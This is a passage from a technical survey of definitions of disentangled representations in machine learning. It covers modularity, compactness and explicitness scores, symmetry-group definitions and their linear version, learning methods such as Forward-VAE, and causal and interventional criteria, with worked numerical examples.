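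Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that compactness makes a code easier to interpret, but they excluded it from their definition for two reasons. First, a single number is a poor way to represent some factors, such as the orientation of an object. An angle of 359° is close to 0°, but a number that runs from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps similar orientations close together, but it isn't compact. Second, forcing a network to find a minimal code may trap training in a poor solution, while a redundant code has many equivalent solutions.

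The argument about angles is stronger because it applies to finished codes. The argument about training shows only that compact codes may be harder to find, and better training methods could weaken it. Eastwood and Williams also accept that networks with standard priors can't be expected to store a circular factor in one dimension. Their experiment showed this effect in three kinds of neural network trained on images of a teapot that varied in azimuth (its rotation about the vertical axis), elevation and three colour components. With random forests as regressors, completeness was 0.28 to 0.59 for azimuth and 0.61 to 0.97 for the other factors.

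Carbonneau and colleagues also rank modularity above compactness, mainly because many useful factors are not single quantities. A light source has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. A speaker's identity depends on pitch, speech rate and other properties that even speech experts cannot list completely. Measuring compactness would require identifying and measuring each of these atomic factors, while measuring modularity only requires checking that lighting or identity has its own part of the code. If a code is both modular and explicit, a decoder can also recover each factor from its own part alone, so using a single factor does not require compactness. Hsu and colleagues rank modularity first, explicitness second and compactness last.

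Without compactness, a definition allows any amount of duplication, because modularity and explicitness don't penalize it. When Carbonneau and colleagues copied each factor into four dimensions, the code scored 1.0 for modularity and explicitness with random forests, but 0.4 for compactness. Some scores in current use also require compactness implicitly. Joshi and colleagues examined a common one that uses correlation to match each factor with a single dimension. For codes that spread each factor over several dimensions, such as a sine and a cosine, this score fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score stayed near 1 for the same codes.

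### Does explicitness require a linear decoder?

Explicitness depends on the kind of decoder allowed. With no limit on the decoder, explicitness is only the old requirement that the representation keep information about the factors. With a linear decoder, the factors must also be easy to extract.

Ridgeway and Mozer favour linear decoding for categorical factors. They argue that explicitness depends on how later processing uses the code, and that a typical neural network layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs. They rank decoders from simpler to more complex: a threshold on one dimension, then a threshold on a weighted sum of all dimensions, then a combination of several thresholds.

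Eastwood and Williams allow both linear and nonlinear regressors but think a nonlinear one probably measures informativeness better. A linear regressor's error depends partly on how the code arranges its information, so informativeness overlaps with disentanglement. The overlap shrinks as the regressor becomes more powerful and disappears if its capacity is unlimited. In the teapot experiment, the choice of regressor changed which code looked more informative. With linear regressors, the average error was 0.37 for a variational autoencoder and 0.23 for InfoGAN, a network that learns to generate images from a code and to recover the code from the images. With random forests, the errors were 0.09 and 0.13, so the autoencoder's code contained more usable information but in a form less accessible to a linear regressor.

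"Linear" is ambiguous, because the result depends on whether one treats a factor as a number or as a set of categories. The circle code from the first section, which uses one number for the column and two for the colour, is an example.

| Test | Column | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression: share of variance explained | 1 | 0.65 |
| Linear classifier for each value: average ranking score | 0.79 | 1 |
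| Unlimited decoder: share of information recovered | 1 | 1 |

Linear regression recovers the column exactly, but it can't map the hues' points on the circle to the numbers 0 to 7. A linear classifier can pick out any hue, because a line can separate any one point on the circle from the rest, but it can't separate column 3 from both columns 2 and 4. The circle code is therefore explicit only about column under linear regression, and only about hue under linear classification.

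Hsu and colleagues make the choice of decoder part of the definition. They use predictive V-information, a generalisation of mutual information in which V is the set of functions that one may use for prediction:

I_V(z → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | z)

Here H_V(y | z) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting y from the code, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the function gives to the true value. H_V(y) is the lowest loss without the code. If V contains every function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. The code made of the first coin and the lamp has 1 bit of V-information about the second coin if V contains every function, but 0 bits if V contains only linear classifiers. Explicitness is I_V divided by H_V(y), averaged over the factors, so it depends on the choice of V. Hsu and colleagues chose linear functions, which makes the result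 the share of variance explained for numerical factors, but they say that others could choose V to fit their needs.

A later extension of Eastwood and Williams's framework instead keeps informativeness separate from how hard the information is to use. It adds two measures, explicitness and size. Explicitness has a narrower meaning here than in Ridgeway and Mozer's paper. It means ease of use, measured by how much capacity a decoder needs to use the code. In the circle code, for instance, colour as a number is fully recoverable but needs a more flexible decoder than the column does. Size measures how large the code is, so a factor stored once scores differently from the same factor stored four times, even if each factor is no longer required to have a single dimension.

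## How do symmetries define a disentangled representation?

Scores for modularity, compactness and explicitness compare a code with a list of factors. Someone must first write this list and decide, for example, whether an object's orientation is one factor or three. Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition that starts from transformations instead. Moving an object to the right changes its column but not its row or colour. They argue that transformations like this, which change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone, give data a structure worth learning. Under their definition, each kind of transformation changes only its own part of a disentangled code.

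Higgins and colleagues took this approach from physics, where the study of symmetries has led to successful predictions. In 1962, for example, Murray Gell-Mann predicted a new particle from a gap in a classification of particles by their symmetries, and experimenters observed it two years later. Higgins and colleagues hoped for a similar benefit in machine perception, because a system that has learned what stays the same when things move or change colour should cope better with objects it has never seen.

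### Groups acting on the grid world

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged. In the grid world this property is the object's identity, since moving or recolouring an object doesn't turn it into a different one. Every symmetry consists of a number of steps to the right, a number up and a number around the circle of hues. With eight columns, eight rows and eight hues, eight steps of one kind lead back to the start, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.

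Together they form a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into one, here by carrying out one transformation after the other. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- Combining a and b and then adding c gives the same result as combining a with the combination of b and c.
- One element, the identity, changes nothing.
- Every element has an inverse that undoes it. The inverse of three steps to the right is five more steps to the right.

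The wrap-around at the edges makes these inverses possible. If the grid had walls, a step to the right would move an object from column 6 to column 7 but leave an object already in column 7 where it is. No transformation could undo this step, because it would have to move some objects from column 7 back to column 6 and leave others in place.

A group describes only how transformations combine, so a group action is needed to specify what they do to a particular set of things. The same step to the right can act on world states by raising y1 by 1 (or changing it from 7 to 0), and on codes by changing some of their numbers. Applying a transformation t to a state y gives the state t·y. In any action, the identity must leave everything unchanged, and a combination of two transformations must have the same effect as applying them one after the other.

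The group of the grid world is a direct product of three smaller groups, G = G1 × G2 × G3, which contain the column steps, the row steps and the colour steps. Each element of a direct product is a list with one entry from each smaller group, and two elements combine entry by entry. For example, (3, 0, 2) stands for three steps to the right and two steps in colour. Combining it with (6, 1, 7) gives (1, 1, 1), because 3 + 6 and 2 + 7 are both one more than a full cycle of 8. Since no entry affects another, the object can move and change colour in either order with the same result.

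### Three conditions

Let f be the factor-to-code map, so that f(y) = e(g(y)). According to Higgins and colleagues, a representation is disentangled with respect to the product G = G1 × … × Gn if it meets three conditions:

1. The group acts on the codes, so each transformation t turns a code z into a code t·z.
2. The map f is equivariant, which means that f(t·y) = t·f(y) for every transformation t and every state y.
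3. The code space splits into parts Z1, …, Zn, and each subgroup Gi changes only its own part Zi.

The left side of the equation for f is the code you get by changing the world and then encoding the new image. The right side is the code you get by encoding the old image and then transforming the result. If the two sides are always equal, an agent that knows how its actions transform the code can work out the next code without seeing the new image.

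Conditions 1 and 2 are easy to meet if the encoder f gives every state its own code. To transform a code z, one can then find the state it stands for, transform that state and encode the result, which gives t·z = f(t·f⁻¹(z)). Codes that no state produces don't matter. So only condition 3 can fail for such an encoder.

The circle code, with one number for the column and two for the colour, meets condition 3 because each kind of step changes only its own numbers. The packed code, z = (8·y1 + y3, 0), fails condition 3 because both kinds of step change the first dimension, a colour step by 1 or −7 and a column step by 8 or −56. All values of z lie on one line, so the plane cannot be split into two subspaces such that each kind of step changes only its own.

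The definition contains no probabilities, so correlations in the data do not affect whether a representation counts as disentangled. If most objects in the left half of the grid were red, column and colour would become dependent, and so would the parts of the code, but the transformations would stay the same. The result does depend on how the group is divided, which can often be done in several ways. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful division is already known.

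### The linear version

The definition allows any action on the code, however complicated, so Higgins and colleagues added a stricter version for codes that are vectors. In this version, called a linear disentangled representation, the parts of the code are subspaces, and each transformation acts by multiplying the code by a matrix. They expect that an agent could learn to predict the effects of its actions much more efficiently from such a code.

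Their example for the grid world uses one complex number per factor:

f(y1, y2, y3) = (exp(2πi·y1/N), exp(2πi·y2/N), exp(2πi·y3/N))

Here N is the number of steps in each cycle, and exp(iθ) is the point on the unit circle at angle θ. With N = 8, each step adds 45°, so an object in column 2 and row 5 with hue 7 has angles 90°, 225° and 315°.

A single step to the right generates the whole group of column steps, because repeating it produces all the others. If s1, s2 and s3 are single steps in column, row and colour, they act on the code as follows:

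s1·(z1, z2, z3) = (exp(2πi/N)·z1, z2, z3)

s2·(z1, z2, z3) = (z1, exp(2πi/N)·z2, z3)

s3·(z1, z2, z3) = (z1, z2, exp(2πi/N)·z3)

Multiplying by exp(2πi/N) adds 45° to an angle. A step to the right therefore takes the first angle from 90° to 135°, which is the angle for column 3, and leaves the other two alone. A step in colour takes the third angle from 315° to 360°. This is the same point as 0°, so hue 7 turns into hue 0 without a special rule for the end of the cycle. In general, the map is equivariant because

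exp(2πi·(y1 + 1)/N) = exp(2πi/N) × exp(2πi·y1/N)

and the same holds for y2 and y3. Each step multiplies one coordinate by a constant, so the action is linear. Each coordinate responds to only one kind of step, so the code is disentangled.

Writing each complex number as a cosine and a sine gives the code six real dimensions. A step rotates one of the three pairs by 45°, using the matrix R with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). For example, column 2 has the pair (0, 1), and multiplying it by R gives (−0.71, 0.71), the pair for column 3. The 6 × 6 matrix for each step has three 2 × 2 blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One block is R, and the other two are the identity matrix I.

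| Step | Column block | Row block | Colour block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | R | I | I |
| Up | I | R | I |
| Next hue | I | I | R |

One real number per cycle would not be enough. A linear action on a single number multiplies it by some constant a. After N steps the number must return to its original value, so aᴺ = 1, and a real a can only be 1 or −1. The number then takes at most two values, v and −v, which cannot distinguish more than two columns. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, drew the consequence for a grid world in which only position varies. Its states have two coordinates, but a linear disentangled code needs four dimensions. (They claim that in two dimensions only a constant code would qualify. Their proof overlooks a = −1, but this exception can't separate all the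 positions unless N is 2.)

The linear version also excludes a code that earlier definitions allow, made up of the first coin and the lamp that shows whether both coins match. With all values written as +1 or −1, turning over the first coin multiplies both elements of the code by −1, and turning over the second multiplies only the lamp by −1. To be linearly disentangled with respect to the two coins, the code would need a part for the second coin that stays fixed when the first coin is turned over. But turning over the first coin reverses every vector except zero, so the code has no such part.

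### Three rotations, one factor

Higgins and colleagues' definition treats an object's rotations about the left–right, front–back and vertical axes as a single factor, although it is natural to list them as three.

The group of rotations is not a direct product of the turns about three axes. In a direct product, elements of different subgroups give the same result in either order, but turns about different axes can give different results. If an arrow points straight up and the axes stay fixed in space, a quarter turn about the left–right axis tips the arrow towards the viewer. The arrow now lies along the front–back axis, so a quarter turn about that axis leaves it pointing at the viewer. In the opposite order, the turn about the front–back axis tips the arrow to the right, and the turn about the left–right axis then leaves it pointing right.

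A disentangled code must therefore represent orientation as a whole in one part, which any rotation can change. Orientation and colour can still have separate parts, because rotating an object and recolouring it gives the same result in either order.

Coordinates that one can change in any order don't necessarily stand for the operations that one wants to separate. The three angles with which a graphics program can describe any orientation have this problem. *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (Qiu, 2022) illustrates it with a simpler example, a portrait that one can shift across an image or rotate about the image's centre. Suppose the subject's nose starts at the centre. Shifting the portrait 3 units to the right and then rotating it by 90° puts the nose 3 units above the centre, while rotating first and then shifting puts it 3 units to the right. One can still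 describe every resulting image by an angle and two distances, and change these three numbers in any order. But changing the angle then turns the subject about their own nose, wherever it is, so the angle doesn't stand for the original rotation about the image's centre.

Qiu turned this into a general condition. A factor is a smooth flow on the set of possible data points: varying it moves a data point along a path, and varying it by t and then by s has the same effect as varying it by t + s. Factors that move each point in linearly independent directions can together serve as local coordinates if and only if they commute, meaning that the order of varying them doesn't matter. Qiu also proved a version for groups, in which several groups acting on the same data form a single product action exactly when their actions commute. In either case, a factor has the same effect on the data whatever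 the values of the others.

### Dimensions and axes

Higgins and colleagues used their definition to settle earlier disagreements about modularity, compactness and explicitness. They keep modularity but apply it to subgroups and the parts of the code that these change, not to single factors and dimensions. They drop compactness, because a part can have as many dimensions as its transformations need. They want the code to contain information about all the factors, but they require linearity only in the linear version of the definition, where it applies to the action. The definition doesn't require a linear decoder for the factors' values.

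The parts don't have to line up with the axes of the code either. If one treats position as a single factor, for example, its two dimensions can be any rotation of the horizontal and vertical directions. A part for colour could use a single number for hue or several numbers for red, green and blue. The whole code space can also be rotated, so even the rotated code for brightness and size satisfies the definition, with its parts along the diagonals.

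The linear version also makes Ridgeway and Mozer's argument about angles exact. If the same matrix must represent every step, a cycle of more than two steps needs two real dimensions.

### Still images are not enough

To illustrate the definition, Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a variant of the β-VAE, on images of such a grid world. The network learned approximately

f(y1, y2, y3) ≈ (λ1·y1, λ2·y2, λ3·y3)

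with a constant λ for each factor. Column, row and colour each had their own axis, and moving right and then up changed the code in roughly the same way as moving up and then right. But a step in this code adds a constant, which isn't a linear action, and the code lost the cycle. The first and last columns are one step apart in the world and at opposite ends of an axis in the code.

The training data made this loss likely, since a collection of separate images doesn't show that an object leaving on the right comes back on the left. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose that in one world a step in colour leads from red to green, from green to blue and from blue back to red. In another world it leads from red to blue, from blue to green and from green back to red. Both worlds have the same states and the same group, and they can produce exactly the same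 set of still images, but the group acts differently. No method can tell from the images alone which action is the right one. With eight hues there are 7! = 5,040 possible cycles. (Their own formula gives more, because it counts the same cycle again for each starting colour.)

They conclude that an agent has to observe transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. To show this, they first trained a variant of CCI-VAE on still images from a world with position only, and again obtained a flat grid. They then trained a second network on transitions to predict how each action changes the code. This network correctly learned that a step off one edge leads to the opposite edge. Under the non-linear definition, the flat grid together with this action is a disentangled representation, so the encoder trained on still images lacked only the action.

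The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a network may still infer the order of states from how similar their images are. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, tested how much CCI-VAE depends on such clues. When images of a ball in neighbouring positions overlapped, CCI-VAE arranged the positions in a grid. They then replaced each image with a list of zeros and a single 1 that marked the ball's position, which made every pair of positions equally similar. CCI-VAE no longer found any structure, but their own method, which learns from sequences of actions, still did.

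### Occlusion and changes that nothing can undo

Equivariance can fail when two states look the same. Suppose a screen hides columns 3 and 4. An object behind it produces the same image, and so the same code, in either column. After one step to the right, an object from column 3 is still hidden, but one from column 4 is visible. The same step would have to map one code to two different codes, so no action can satisfy condition 2.

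Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem in theory, but argue that an agent can often resolve it in practice by active sensing, for example by moving until it can see behind the screen. This only helps an agent that can move and remember what it saw, so the problem remains for an encoder that receives one fixed image at a time.

Other changes have no inverse. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe an agent that eats an item in its environment. If nothing can bring the item back, eating it isn't part of any symmetry group, even though the item's presence is one way the world can vary. They also note that adding an obstacle to the grid world breaks the group structure near the obstacle but not elsewhere. They suggest starting from these local symmetries to learn an approximate version of the code.

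Qiu's definition accommodates some such cases because it is local, meaning that a factor only has to allow small changes around a given data point. An object in the middle of a room can move a little in any direction and back, even though a wall would eventually stop it. The local definition is also less strict about cyclic factors. A single number is a valid local coordinate for the hour hand of a clock over part of the dial. By this standard, the flat code that CCI-VAE learned for the grid world is close to ideal, although it does not satisfy the linear version.

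But flows describe only continuous change. Qiu treats a discrete change, such as replacing the person in a portrait with someone else, as a jump between separate clusters of data and does not cover it. Eating an item would presumably also be such a jump.

### Learning the transformations

Higgins and colleagues assumed that the group and its division were known, and did not offer a learning method. They suggested that agents could discover useful divisions by acting in the world and observing what stays the same.

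Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proposed a method for the linear version called Forward-VAE. Its code for the position-only world has four dimensions, and each action (left, right, up or down) has a 4 × 4 matrix. During training, only one 2 × 2 block of each matrix can change. The usual loss for a variational autoencoder gets an additional term, the squared distance between the code of the next image and the code that the matrix predicts:

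(A·z_t − z_{t+1})²

The trained blocks were very close to rotations of about 60° per step. But the researchers had chosen the block structure in advance, which also fixed how the group was divided. When they let every matrix entry change, the network still learned a linear action but no longer separated horizontal and vertical position.

Quessard and colleagues removed much of this prior knowledge. They assumed only that rotations of an n-dimensional code can represent the transformations. Any such rotation is a product of n(n − 1)/2 rotations, each in the plane of two coordinates, so with four dimensions the network learns six angles for each action. During training, the network encodes one image, applies the matrices for the next few actions to the code and decodes the results. The loss measures how much these decoded images differ from the images that actually followed. It also includes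 the squares of all angles except the largest for each action, which encourages disentanglement because an action with a single non-zero angle affects only two dimensions.

In a 10 × 10 grid world, this method found the ideal solution. The up and down actions rotated one pair of dimensions by 36° in opposite directions, and left and right did the same to the other pair, so ten steps in one direction made a full circle. Without the penalty, the network still learned the cycles, but each action mixed the dimensions. The disentangled representations gave better predictions over long sequences of actions.

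A second experiment tested the conclusion about rotations. The images showed a teapot that could turn by 72° about each of three axes, against a background that could be any of five colours. The network had a five-dimensional code and was given no information about which of the eight actions belonged together. It used three dimensions for all the rotations and the other two for colour, as the definition requires.

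Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, identified a weakness of codes like the one for the teapot. In three or more dimensions, some rotations leave a given vector unchanged. For example, a three-dimensional vector that turns with an object stays the same when the object rotates around it, so the vector can't fully record the object's orientation.

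Marchetti and colleagues instead store the transformation itself. One part of the code, the class, stays the same under every transformation and describes, for example, an object's shape. The other part, the pose, is an element of the group, such as a 3 × 3 rotation matrix, and a transformation acts on it by multiplication. For two images x and x′ with a known transformation t between them, the loss is small if their classes match and the pose of x′ equals t times the pose of x. They proved that a code with zero loss preserves all the information, provided different classes have different codes. The zero point of the pose is arbitrary and may differ from one class to another.

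This guarantee depends on knowing the group and on the assumption that every transformation except the identity changes every data point. A teapot meets this condition under rotation, but a plain ball looks the same from every side, so a data set containing both would violate it.

*CFASL* (Jung, Jeong and Kim, 2024) uses random pairs of images without any information about factors or actions, so it needs more assumptions than methods that have this information. Its network learns a collection of matrices, divided into sections, and represents the difference between two images as a combination of them. Extra loss terms push matrices in the same section to change the code in the same direction, and matrices in different sections to change it in perpendicular directions. Jung and colleagues report better disentanglement than earlier methods. But random pairs of still images contain no more information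 about actions than the images do separately, so the theorem of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues still applies, and the assumptions in the loss have to replace the information that other methods get from transitions. CFASL also assumes that each symmetry should change a single latent dimension. Jung and colleagues attribute this assumption to Higgins and colleagues, whose definition has no such requirement.

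### Measuring the linear version

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2022) scores a code against the linear definition, using data whose transformations are known. If every image is a transformed version of one base image, each image's transformation can be undone on its code. In an equivariant code, every result equals the code of the base image. The score is the average squared distance of the results from their mean, so 0 is best.

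Suppose the images show an object at four angles. The table compares a code that places the angles on a circle with one that places them in a row.

| Angle | Circle | Circle, rotation undone | Row | Row, rotation undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| 270° | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) |

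The circle gets a score of 0 and the row gets 0.75. A code might turn two or three times as fast as the object, so Tonnaer and colleagues try several whole-number multiples of the angle and keep the lowest score, which for the row is still 0.75. When there is more than one factor, they first isolate the variation that each factor causes and find the plane in which most of it lies.

They scored codes for five image data sets, three with two cyclic factors each and two with many different objects that each rotate about one axis. None of the six standard variational autoencoders, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, scored well. Their own network scored very well on all five, partly because its training loss includes a simplified version of the score. It also requires the group to be specified in advance, but it doesn't need a label for every transition. On the data sets with two cyclic factors,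 a limited number of labelled pairs was enough, and so were 50 random paths of 100 steps each.

Earlier methods did not transfer reliably to these data. Quessard and colleagues' method scored fairly well on three of the five datasets but poorly on the other two. Forward-VAE did not produce reasonable results on any of them, although Tonnaer and colleagues confirmed that it works in the small world it was designed for.

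Codes that scored well on this measure also scored well on many older ones, including Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score. The main exceptions were the mutual information gap and a similar score, both of which require one dimension per factor. The converse did not hold, because codes with high scores on older measures often failed to represent the cycles.

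## Should disentanglement be defined by what interventions do?

A symmetry group contains only reversible changes, so it leaves out events such as eating an item. Causal definitions can cover such events. They are based on how the code responds to an intervention, which sets a factor to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. An intervention need not be reversible. Painting every object red, for example, destroys the information about their earlier colours.

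### Seeing a value and setting it

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in some colours. A milder version shows how seeing a colour differs from setting it. Suppose two printers make equally many objects, each a cube or a ball and either red or blue. Printer A makes 90% cubes and uses red plastic for 90% of its objects. Printer B makes 10% cubes and uses red plastic for 10%. Within each printer's output, shape and colour are independent.

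A red object came from printer A with a probability of 0.9, so it is probably a cube:

p(cube | red) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If someone instead picks an object at random and paints it red, its colour reveals nothing about the printer:

p(cube | do(red)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Judea Pearl's notation do(…) marks a value that someone has set. The printer is a confounder, a common cause that makes shape and colour dependent although neither affects the other.

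*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes an intervention as surgery on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Setting a variable removes all arrows into it and leaves the others in place. In the paper's example, two genes have the same correlation with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces it, but knocking out the gene that only shares a cause with the trait has no effect on it.

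### Factors that share causes but do not cause each other

Suter and colleagues begin with the process that generates the data, and only then turn to the code. They call a process disentangled if one can write it as

yi = fi(ci, ni), x = g(y1, …, yK, nx)

where ci stands for the hidden causes that affect factor yi, and the n's are independent noise. Two factors can have hidden causes in common, but no factor appears in another factor's equation. The two printers meet this condition. Suter and colleagues prove several consequences:

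- The factors can be dependent, but they are independent once the hidden causes are known.
- Setting one factor does not change the distribution of another, so p(yi | do(yj)) = p(yi).
- Knowing the observation x generally makes the factors dependent, even if they were independent before. With the two coins, for example, anyone who sees the lamp can infer one coin from the other.
- The factors contain all the information about the hidden causes that is relevant to x, so a code does not need to represent the printer separately.
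- The rule that produces x from the factors stays the same when the distribution of the factors changes.

They require that the code represent the information in the factors, and that setting one factor not affect the part of the code that represents another. Several dimensions may represent one factor, as the cosine and sine of an angle do. This is close to modularity with explicitness, except that modularity now depends on what can change a dimension. In the printer example, a dimension that records only shape carries 0.32 bits of information about colour, but painting an object does not change that dimension's value.

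### The interventional robustness score

To measure how well one latent dimension resists changes in the wrong factors, Suter and colleagues use the following steps:

1. Choose a factor, set it to one of its values, and calculate the mean of the latent dimension while the other factors vary.
2. Set the other factors as well, and measure how far the latent dimension moves from that mean.
3. Keep the largest distance over all settings of the other factors.
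4. Average this worst case over the values of the chosen factor, weighted by their frequency.
5. Divide the result by the dimension's largest distance from its overall mean when no factor is fixed, and subtract the ratio from 1.
6. Repeat the steps for every factor and keep the highest score. The factor with this score is the one that the dimension is taken to represent.

Suppose y1 and y2 are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the code is z = (y1 + 0.2·y2, y2). The first dimension should represent only y1, but it also depends on y2.

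| y1 | y2 | z1 | Mean of z1 for this y1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The overall mean of z1 is 0.6, and its largest distance from that mean is also 0.6. The score for y1 is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83, and the score for y2 is 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 0.17. z1 gets the higher score, 0.83, and counts as representing y1. The second dimension gets 1. Suter and colleagues weight each dimension by its largest distance from its mean, which gives the whole code a score of 0.91.

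Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score for z1 is 0, because z1 has a different value in each of the four states and so carries 1 bit about each factor. That score would stay at 0 if the leak were ten times smaller, while the robustness score would rise to 0.98. For the code made of the first coin and the lamp, the robustness score is correctly 1 for the coin and 0 for the lamp, whereas Eastwood and Williams's score was the maximum for the lamp and lower for the coin.

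Relying on the worst case can assign a dimension to a factor it carries almost no information about. Suppose y2 has 100 equally likely values, and z1 equals y1 except that it is 1 higher for one of those values. Then z1 carries 0.96 bits about y1 and 0.04 bits about y2. But the robustness score is 0.34 for y1 and 0.66 for y2, so the rule in step 6 assigns z1 to y2.

Suter and colleagues compared the scores on five kinds of variational autoencoder, each with ten latent dimensions. Dimensions with high mutual information scores tended to be robust, but there were exceptions. One dimension that represented an object's scale was in the top 18% on Eastwood and Williams's measure and the top 33% on Ridgeway and Mozer's, but in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the object's position or orientation could shift it considerably. Suter and colleagues recommend using both types of measure.

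They can estimate the score without carrying out any interventions, provided that the data come with labels for the factors. Given a disentangled process, the effect of setting yj is

p(x | do(yj)) = Σ p(x | yj, other factors) p(other factors)

where the sum runs over all values of the other factors. In practice this means giving less weight to combinations that the hidden causes make common, such as red cubes. But if the printers never made blue cubes, no weighting could show how the encoder responds to one.

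### Independent mechanisms, dependent variables

The idea of changing one part of a process without changing the rest also applies when variables cause each other. A variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state it, changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

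Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitudes may be distributed differently in the two countries, but the physical process that makes higher places colder is much the same. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Share of stations | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| All stations that are high | 0.50 | 0.80 |
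| High stations that are cold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low stations that are cold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All stations that are cold | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cold stations that are high | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The joint distribution can be written as p(altitude) × p(temperature | altitude), where only the first term differs between the countries, or as p(temperature) × p(altitude | temperature), where both terms differ. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call the first factorisation, which follows the causal order, disentangled and the second entangled.

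Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent in both countries, although their mechanisms are independent. People can build stations higher up without changing the physics that makes higher stations colder. A penalty on total correlation would discourage a network from giving altitude and temperature separate dimensions, even though this code would separate the variables and preserve their mechanisms.

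### When setting one factor changes another

*Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses images of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The pendulum's angle and the light's position determine where the shadow falls and how long it is. Suter and colleagues' definition excludes this process because some of its factors cause others. But the pendulum and its shadow are different things, and ideally a code would represent them separately.

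Changing only one factor no longer has an obvious meaning. In a simplified version, y1 is the pendulum's position, y2 = 2·y1 + n2 is the shadow's position, and n2 stands for all other influences on the shadow. At the start, y1 = 1 and n2 = 0.5. The table compares a code that copies the two positions with one whose second dimension mixes them.

| Intervention | Code (y1, y2) | Code (y1, y2 − 2·y1) |
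|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Set y1 to 2 | (2, 4.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Set y2 to 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Set y1 to 2 and keep y2 at 2.5 | (2, 2.5) | (2, −1.5) |

If the shadow follows the pendulum, moving the pendulum changes both dimensions of the code that copies the positions, but only one dimension of the mixed code. A rule that each intervention may change only one dimension would therefore select the mixed code. If one holds the shadow in place while moving the pendulum, the rule would instead select the code that copies the positions. Holding the shadow in place is a second intervention, which is easy in a graphics program but strange with a real lamp and pendulum.

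Komanduri and colleagues let the change propagate and keep one latent variable for each factor. Changing one factor then means replacing one mechanism. Setting y1 replaces whatever determined the pendulum's position, and the rule y2 = 2·y1 + n2 stays in force. They therefore require the learned model to match the true mechanisms as well as the true factors, a condition they call causal mechanism equivalence. It has three parts:

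1. After reordering, each learned variable corresponds to one true factor.
2. The statistics that describe each variable's distribution given its direct causes match the true ones up to a scaling coefficient.
3. The function that sets the parameters of this distribution from the direct causes and the variable's label also matches up to that coefficient.

A pair of Gaussian variables shows why matching the factors may not be enough. In one model, y1 has variance 1 and y2 equals y1 plus independent noise with variance 1. In another, y2 has variance 2 and y1 equals y2/2 plus independent noise with variance 0.5. Both models give y1 and y2 the same joint distribution. But setting y2 to 5 leaves the mean of y1 at 0 in the first model and changes it to 2.5 in the second.

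The two models differ in the direction of the arrow. If the graph is fixed, an exact joint distribution determines each variable's distribution given its causes, at least for values that occur. Komanduri and colleagues' own counterexample uses the same graph for the true and the learned model, so it is less convincing than the Gaussian pair. Their method, ICM-VAE, also assumes the graph is known and requires a label for every factor. On the pendulum images it reached 0.997 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, compared with 0.182 for a β-VAE that had no labels. This score compares latent variables with factors and does not test the mechanisms.

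### Recovery up to order and scale

Research on causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from data such as images, usually sets a simpler standard. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states it as

zj = ψj(yπ(j)) for every j

where π reorders the factors and each ψj is an invertible function of a single number. Each latent dimension then contains one true factor, possibly on a different scale. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) uses "disentanglement" as another name for this standard, with the added condition that the functions and their inverses are smooth. For brightness and size, the code (size³, −2·brightness) passes. The rotated code fails because each dimension depends on both factors, and so does the mixed code for the pendulum.

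A code that meets the standard is modular if modularity is judged by which factors each dimension depends on, rather than which factors it carries information about. The code is also compact, and it is explicit if the decoder can undo each ψj. A linear decoder may not be able to, as the cube in the example shows. Conversely, a code meets the standard if each dimension depends on only one factor, every factor is recoverable, there are no spare dimensions, and no factor is a function of the others. With more dimensions than factors, a code can be modular and explicit but still fail, as the circle code does because it uses two numbers for colour. A weaker standard that asks only for the recovery of blocks of variables would accept the circle code if a block can have more dimensions than its factor.

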